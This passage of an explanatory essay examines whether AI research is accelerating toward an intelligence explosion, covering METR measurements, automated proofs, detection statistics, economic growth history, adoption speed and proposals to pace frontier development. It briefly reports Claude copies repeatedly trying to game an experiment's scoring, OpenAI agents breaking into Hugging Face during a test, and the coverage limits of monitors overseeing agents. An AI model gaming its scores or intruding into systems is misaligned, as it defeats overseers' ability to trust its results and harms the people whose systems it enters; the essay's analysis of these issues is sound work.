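Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the tasks. METR's tasks are easy to check, and their instructions include everything the AI needs. A researcher's request may depend on something nobody wrote down, such as why last month's training run failed. The two measures also treat human help differently. METR's systems work alone, so a slow recovery from a mistake still counts as a success, whereas a researcher who sees an agent making a mistake may step in just to save time. Naam accepts that the comparison is not like for like. METR's own estimates are also imprecise, and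 the plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

A test from November supports Naam's basic point that benchmark scores overstate what models can do. Epoch AI's staff gave six models real tasks from their own jobs, according to its article *Our latest work*, and none of the models met the standard the staff expect of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability.

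The 15-minute figure can mislead in the other direction. If a day's work consisted of 32 quarter-hour tasks and an agent had an 86% chance of completing each one, it would get through the day without help less than 1% of the time. But agents can notice and repair mistakes, so failures do not have to accumulate like this. OpenAI recorded successes on tasks of four to eight hours in which nobody intervened.

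How much the gap matters depends on whether it is closing. METR's horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024, and Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI will complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. Naam estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol should have a benchmark horizon of about four hours, 16 times the figure for OpenAI's real research. That gap is four doublings, so if both horizons doubled every three months, real research would lag the benchmark by only a year, and the forecast would move to mid-2029. However, Naam found that the July results were close to the average since January, which suggests that the horizon for real research is growing more slowly. OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose over those months, but seven months of data are too few to establish the trend.

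### Where a computer can check the answer

Mathematics shows how quickly machines can go from helping to leading when results are easy to check. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, tracks how badly models predict the next fragment of text. On a logarithmic scale, this error fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. The first improvement took the models from fluent conversation to useful step-by-step reasoning. The second, only slightly larger, brought what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. He stresses that nobody could have predicted that those abilities would appear at that point.

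People contributed to the best-known results in different ways. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, but it is disputed whether the agents came up with the approach. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he was doing with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

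Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in November, began with much more human guidance from Alpöge, a specialist who chose the problem himself. By his own account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), he steered the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof filled 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) records that Lean's community certified the proof the day after its release, though nobody could have read that much in a day.

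Only some AI research can be checked against a clear score. In an Anthropic experiment, nine copies of Claude worked by themselves on an open problem in AI safety, how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that they did far better than human researchers. But they also repeatedly tried to game the scoring, and the benefit disappeared when Anthropic applied the winning method to its production models. People had picked the problem, and Anthropic admits that its clear score made it unusually easy to automate.

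Sudden jumps are therefore most likely in the parts of AI research where results can be tested quickly and reliably, such as making a given program run faster. The mathematical results do not show that judgement about research directions will improve as suddenly, but they do mean that the absence of AL5 work in August 2026 is weak evidence about what machines will be able to do a year later.

### Faster research before autonomous research

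METR found that Anthropic's models had gained on the company's index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes this measurement. METR had unusually close access. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. That conclusion doesn't cover the chips that researchers use for experiments, so it only partly answers the sceptics' objection that Anthropic was simply spending more.

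The speed-up came mainly from AI that assisted people. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he noted METR's view that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. So research can accelerate well before machines do it alone. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking that possibility.

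The estimate could be too high or too low. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's reservations that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look impressive. But automating more of the research could speed it up further. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress in the next 12 months, though it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation. Anthropic removed a majority of the most informative evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). McCandlish defended the cuts, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a road map.

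METR gave little weight to employees' estimates of their own productivity. In quick Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Even if that were accurate, individual speed does not translate directly into company progress. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos, the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed this and guessed that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough. METR's later result fits Redwood's guess better. If AI did cause most of the doubling, Anthropic's estimate would require its staff to have become something like 40 times as productive, well above even the highest estimate in the Slack polls.

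### Could anyone recognise the onset in time?

AI progress can speed up without automated research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, when AI was doing little AI research. The likely causes were reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. Epoch identified the change well after it happened.

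Li and colleagues worked out how soon an ideal observer could tell an explosion from steady growth. In their model, improvements either arrive at a constant average rate, or each one raises the rate by the same percentage. The observer sees every improvement, knows the starting rate and that percentage, and has to decide between the two possibilities after a fixed number of improvements. If the increase per improvement is small, the number needed is approximately:

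n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

Here z depends on how often the observer may be wrong, and is about 1.64 if the chances of a false alarm and of a missed explosion are both 5%. The other term, ℓ, is the increase in the natural logarithm of the rate with each improvement, so it is about 0.01 if the rate rises by 1%. If ℓ is half as large, the observer needs only about 1.6 times as many improvements, because the difference between the two patterns keeps growing, which makes the hundredth wait much more informative than the second.

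The next table shows the formula's results for the returns to research effort that Chan and colleagues used, in a loop where capability initially doubles about every four and a half months. The times are averages, and the last row is rough because the formula assumes small steps.

| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Time until detection | Pace of progress by then | Time left before the model's singularity |
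| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 130 | 7 months | 1.7 times the original | 10 months |
| 10% | 29 | 11 months | 3 times | 6 months |
| 100% | 8 | 17 months | 9 times | 2 months |

A careful observer gets most of a year's warning if progress comes in many small steps, but if it comes in a few large ones, the statistics are conclusive only when the explosion is nearly over. These numbers too are only illustrations, and real observers are in a much worse position than the ideal one assumed here.

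Observers cannot easily say what counts as an improvement. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, which it sorted into 372 families of related results. A day later it withdrew three because of a sign error. An observer counting ideas could have recorded 722, 719 or 372. The ideal test also leaves out a third possibility, a speed-up that later levels off, which would at first look like the start of an explosion.

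Outsiders also see the evidence late. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that the pace has not changed apart from a single jump. The estimated speed-up was 1.7-fold in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and it reached 1.9-fold only when METR included newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

Better indicators would have to come from inside the companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mostly from capability benchmarks, may not reflect how much real work AI has taken over. They propose metrics for the extent of automation and for its effects on progress and oversight. One is capital's share of research spending, which should rise as a company spends less on people and more on machines that do their work. It would also rise if the company bought more chips for ordinary experiments.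 Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to report separately what they spend on staff, on computing power for experiments and on computing power for AI systems that do research. Economists who estimate the strength of the feedback loop still lack data on spending for those AI systems.

The proposed metrics would also show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety work, and whether people can still oversee the research. Anthropic has published some figures of this kind. In one week of July, about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety. In August, around 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform. One automated monitor checked their actions before they were carried out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, of which about 50 reached a person. These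 figures show how much the monitors covered but not how many harmful actions they missed.

A company can also set a threshold in advance, but people may still disagree about whether the company has crossed it. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra, who works at METR, read the November assessment and thought the company had already passed it. McCandlish promised that Anthropic's own analysis would follow within weeks. A few weeks of uncertainty matters little while research runs at twice its old speed, but at ten times the old speed, five weeks would bring about as much progress as a year used to.

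Recognising the start of a rapid transition would help only if somebody could then slow it. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week. But researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the reduction, so the total hardly changed.

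## Whether a leap in machines becomes a leap in society

An AI company could double its pace of research several times over while hospitals, farms and governments carried on much as before. Some writers expect the rest of the world to leap too, because the world economy has started growing much faster before, first with farming and later with industry. Others point out that useful inventions have usually taken decades to change how people work.

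### Farming, industry and a possible next jump

The economist Robin Hanson treats history as a series of "growth modes", long periods in which the world economy doubles at a steady rate. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted three such modes to estimates of world output over two million years:

| Mode | When it began to dominate | Time for the economy to double |
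| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years |
| Farming | About 4900 BC | 909 years |
| Industry | About 2020 | 6.3 years |

The economy doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson thought this could happen within a century, perhaps when computers replace most human labour. In his illustration, the change is barely noticeable at first, with growth only 6% faster than the year before. Within six years, the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

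Hanson's forecast depends heavily on how he joins the modes together. A simpler version, which adds up four exponential curves, fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. In that version, the next doubling time could be anything from about two and a half weeks to four years. The 6.3-year doubling time is also an extrapolation. The economy was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, which he explained as the middle of a slow changeover to industry. But growth has not sped up since, and at the usual 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double. In a later version of the paper, Hanson (2000) said only that the pattern "weakly suggests" another mode.

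Hanson's model describes the jumps but doesn't explain them. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) proposed a mechanism. An invention costs the same to develop however many people use it, so if everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. For most of history, better technology fed more people, who then invented more. The population's growth rate should therefore rise in proportion to its size, which is the hyperbolic pattern that von Foerster and colleagues found. By Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, by 0.073% a year from then to 1600, and by about 2% a year in the 1960s.

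Kremer also tested the idea on regions that had lost contact. Rising seas around 10,000 BC separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. By 1500, the larger the region, the more advanced its technology. There was a 1 in 24 probability of that order arising by chance. Kremer's model was less accurate about how much the regions differed. When he set it to match the Old World's population density, it predicted about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, but he estimated the real figure at 0.36. The four regions also differed in many ways other than size.

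### What the early data can support

Kremer and Hanson relied largely on the same source, a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. For most of the period, Hanson's output figures mostly restate population figures, so the two studies do not confirm each other. Guinnane (2023) warns that historians have only a rough idea of most regions' populations before 1500, and considers statistical results based on the atlas unreliable. McEvedy and Jones often inferred a population from their view of the local economy, so their figures already contain some of the link between population and the economy that economists use them to test.

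A modest error in the population estimates would remove much of the early acceleration in growth. Kremer put the world's population in the year 1 at 170 million. If it was 255 million, growth barely accelerated, from 0.042% a year before that date to 0.047% a year between then and 1600. If it was 340 million, growth slowed after the year 1.

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend. A single jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well and would give less reason to expect another one.

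The economist David Roodman, who wrote Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, disagreed in a comment on Garfinkel's post. The curve still reaches infinity if the growth rate keeps rising as a power of output, even if it doesn't rise in exact proportion. Roodman estimates that since 10,000 BC, each doubling of output has raised the growth rate by about 46%, which meets that condition. But he calls the data very bad and accepts that growth may have sped up in a few episodes, possibly all of them in the past.

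These few transitions show that growth is not fixed at 3% a year. But two jumps, or three if the evolution of larger brains counts as an earlier mode of growth, are far too few to predict when another will come or how large it will be. The transitions were also slow compared with a human life. People who lived on domesticated plants and animals had been growing in number for several thousand years before farming became dominant.

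History is more useful for explaining why growth stopped accelerating. According to a 2021 report by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), rising output used to produce more workers, until falling birth rates broke that link in the late nineteenth century. Machines that did the work of people would restore that link. The case for another jump therefore depends mainly on whether machines can replace labour, and much less on curves fitted to ancient populations.

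### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the world about as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they reject the picture of AI as a separate, superintelligent species. They separate the path from invention to social change into four stages, and Narayanan illustrated these with AI programming in slides for a World Bank conference:

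- Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model.
- Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor.
- Early users learn what the product is good for, for example by making simple apps of their own.
- Organizations, laws and habits adapt, perhaps until everyone has software made just for them.

Each stage has its own maximum speed, and the last is usually the slowest because it requires people to agree on changes. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious to everyone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites the US drug regulator, which must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead and held a key meeting on a Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out.

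This argument does not assume that AI progress will stall. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change whether people accept their view. They make the same point about recursive self-improvement. An AI system that improves by redesigning itself does not thereby gain a hospital's trust, rewrite a contract or change a law. Someone could therefore accept every optimistic estimate of the returns to research effort and still expect society to change slowly.

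They also wrote in the guide that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. That now looks wrong, given the speed-up METR measured at Anthropic a year later. But they said the prediction was not central to their argument.

### A billion users and few reorganized firms

Software should be one of the easiest industries for AI to change, because programmers adopted it early and their product needs no factory. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

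Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much of the work of producing a release lies outside coding. If AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and changed nothing else, a 30% rise in releases would mean that about 64% of the work was in other tasks, such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. The calculation uses the highest figure for coding activity and ignores the possibility that each release got better. The downloads suggest another limit, that people want only so many new programs.

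Surveys of other workplaces found similar results. In February 2026, The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* reported a large survey in which 80% of firms said AI had not affected their productivity or employment. Sam Altman called the spread of AI "surprisingly slow". US census data from November 2025 suggested that the share of workers using AI on the job had fallen slightly, to 11%, according to Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening*. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*, from August 2026, cites a global survey in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used agents.

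Yet hardly any product has spread as fast as the chatbot. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (October 2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports 1.2 billion users across all the company's products. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026).

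These numbers conflict less than they seem to. Anyone with a phone can try a chatbot in a minute, and nobody else has to change anything. A company that wants agents to handle its purchasing has to connect them to its records, decide who answers for their mistakes and retrain its staff. So people can take up AI quickly, as the billion users have, while organizations may still be slow to rebuild themselves around it. Widespread personal use does remove one cause of delay, because many employees of a firm that reorganizes now will already know the tools.

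### Machines that need not wait

An autonomous machine may not have to pass through all four stages, since it can do the work itself before an organization learns how to use it. This could happen in three places.

One place where automation could spread quickly is inside the AI companies. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work to become fully automated. It is mostly digital and often easy to score, and the companies have unmatched data on how their own staff work. A company that builds a better research agent can also use it first, without approval from a hospital or court. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the company still depends on others for chips and electricity. That is true, but a feedback loop in which AI research improves only the software needs little more of either.

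AI can also affect society through the internet before organizations adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which leaves many opportunities to intervene. However, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before any customer had used them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that continues their essay, that an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt anything. They answer that society can still build up its defences. That may be right, but the defenders include hospitals, banks and local governments, which have to adopt those defences at their usual pace.

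New firms are the third place. An old company may take years to reorganize, but a start-up could rely on machines from its first day. Suppose that such firms make up 0.1% of the economy and double in size every year, while everything else grows by 3%:

| Years from the start | Automated firms' share of the economy | Growth of the whole economy that year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 1.4% | 4.4% |
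| 7 | 9% | 12% |
| 10 | 43% | 45% |

For the first four years, the national statistics would hardly change. Hanson made the same point about past jumps, in which a new mode grew inside the old economy long before it affected the total. The surveys from 2026 are therefore weak evidence against a jump that begins in a small sector. But the table's figures depend on these firms continuing to find customers, land, permits and suppliers. As the firms grew, they would have to deal more with the slow institutions they had avoided at the start.

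Slow adoption is therefore a strong objection to a sudden leap in living standards or in the economy as a whole. It is a weaker objection to a singularity-like event, because slow institutions would help make one possible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this by imagining the last century at ten times its real speed, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

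### An automation singularity without superintelligence

People could also lose control of machines slowly, by adopting them. *Three AI Futures*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, calls two popular visions unlikely, one in which people merge with superintelligent machines and one in which automation brings abundance for all. It warns instead of an "automation singularity", in which large numbers of ordinary agents end up running society without caring about anyone in it.

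The column uses four stages from a book by S. M. Sohn, in which AI first assists workers, then does their jobs, then runs companies and finally runs governments. None of these stages requires AI to surpass people in general intelligence. Many firms already use chatbots that allow no exceptions and make it hard to reach a human, and office software encodes rules that people must follow to get a service. The column predicts that as agents take over larger networks without supervision, they will set their own goals and cut off people who do not comply.

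Anyone who has tried to dispute a bill has met the early steps. The last step has much less support, because today's unhelpful systems save money as their owners intend, and the owners can change them. A system can be inflexible without having goals of its own. The process would also be gradual, so "singularity" here means a break in how people live rather than a burst of progress, and the process would not be a singularity-like event.

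But the column exposes a weakness in the case for slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor see the long delay between invention and use as a series of chances to steer the technology. People may not take those chances if each step saves money and looks harmless by itself. For example, an airline that automates its complaints desk does not consider whether every other company is doing the same.

### Choosing a slower pace

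Companies and governments could limit the speed of the transition, which all the forecasts so far only try to predict. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but proposed a law to limit the speed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

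The wait would set a minimum generation time. If every round of improvement included a wait of two or three months, a company could complete at most four to six rounds a year. That rules out a mathematical singularity but not an abrupt change. If each round doubled capability, it would still grow 16-fold to 64-fold in a year. If people had been doubling it once a year, machines would make four to six years of progress in one. A company might also avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as "much stronger". Two or three months would be long enough to test a model properly, but not to write a law in response to the results.

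OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want to limit capability instead. They proposed that the companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise that limit only when they can show adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). Such a limit could prevent a 64-fold gain in one year, which a wait would allow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions both kinds of restriction, including a cap on the gain in any one month and compulsory pauses at set levels of capability.

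OpenAI suggests limiting capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures and offered to cooperate, but objected to the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He argues that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Using it to set a limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at its tasks without making it better at predicting text. Pachocki has pointed out that perplexity does not show which abilities will appear, so even with honest scores, regulators could set a precise limit without knowing what it would allow.

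### Rivals and verification

Any company that waits gives its rivals time to catch up. Research that Chan and colleagues cite put open models, which anyone can download, about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026. If only the leader paused for 60 to 90 days in each round, two rounds would use up that lead. This is why Amodei wants a law and Altman and Brockman want an agreement. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Chan and colleagues take seriously a similar danger, that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except the one it favours.

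A national law would not bind other countries, and Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments could maintain restrictions on AI internationally. Treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons work as well as they do because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make and hide. But the main techniques for building AI are public, and rival states can match the leading models within months. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather focus on making society harder to attack, although they see some value in testing models before release because it gives defenders time to prepare.

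Limits on automated research are especially difficult to verify. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, but the same chips can switch within a day from answering customers' questions to looking for better algorithms. A better algorithm may be a few lines of code. Checking that a company had observed a 90-day wait would mean examining what its models were working on, and companies guard that information closely. Limits can also fail when a company intends to follow them, as happened in August when OpenAI's researchers responded to the limits on Astra by moving to other models.

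Chan and colleagues suggest several partial remedies. Governments could place auditors inside the companies, much as the United States keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants. They could also arrange with data centre operators to pause specific research jobs in an emergency, and fund research into ways of checking compliance with an international agreement. Rival states could begin with smaller steps, such as telling each other about incidents. These measures take time to set up, so a government that waited for clear signs of an explosion would have to negotiate the rules when machines were already determining the pace of change.
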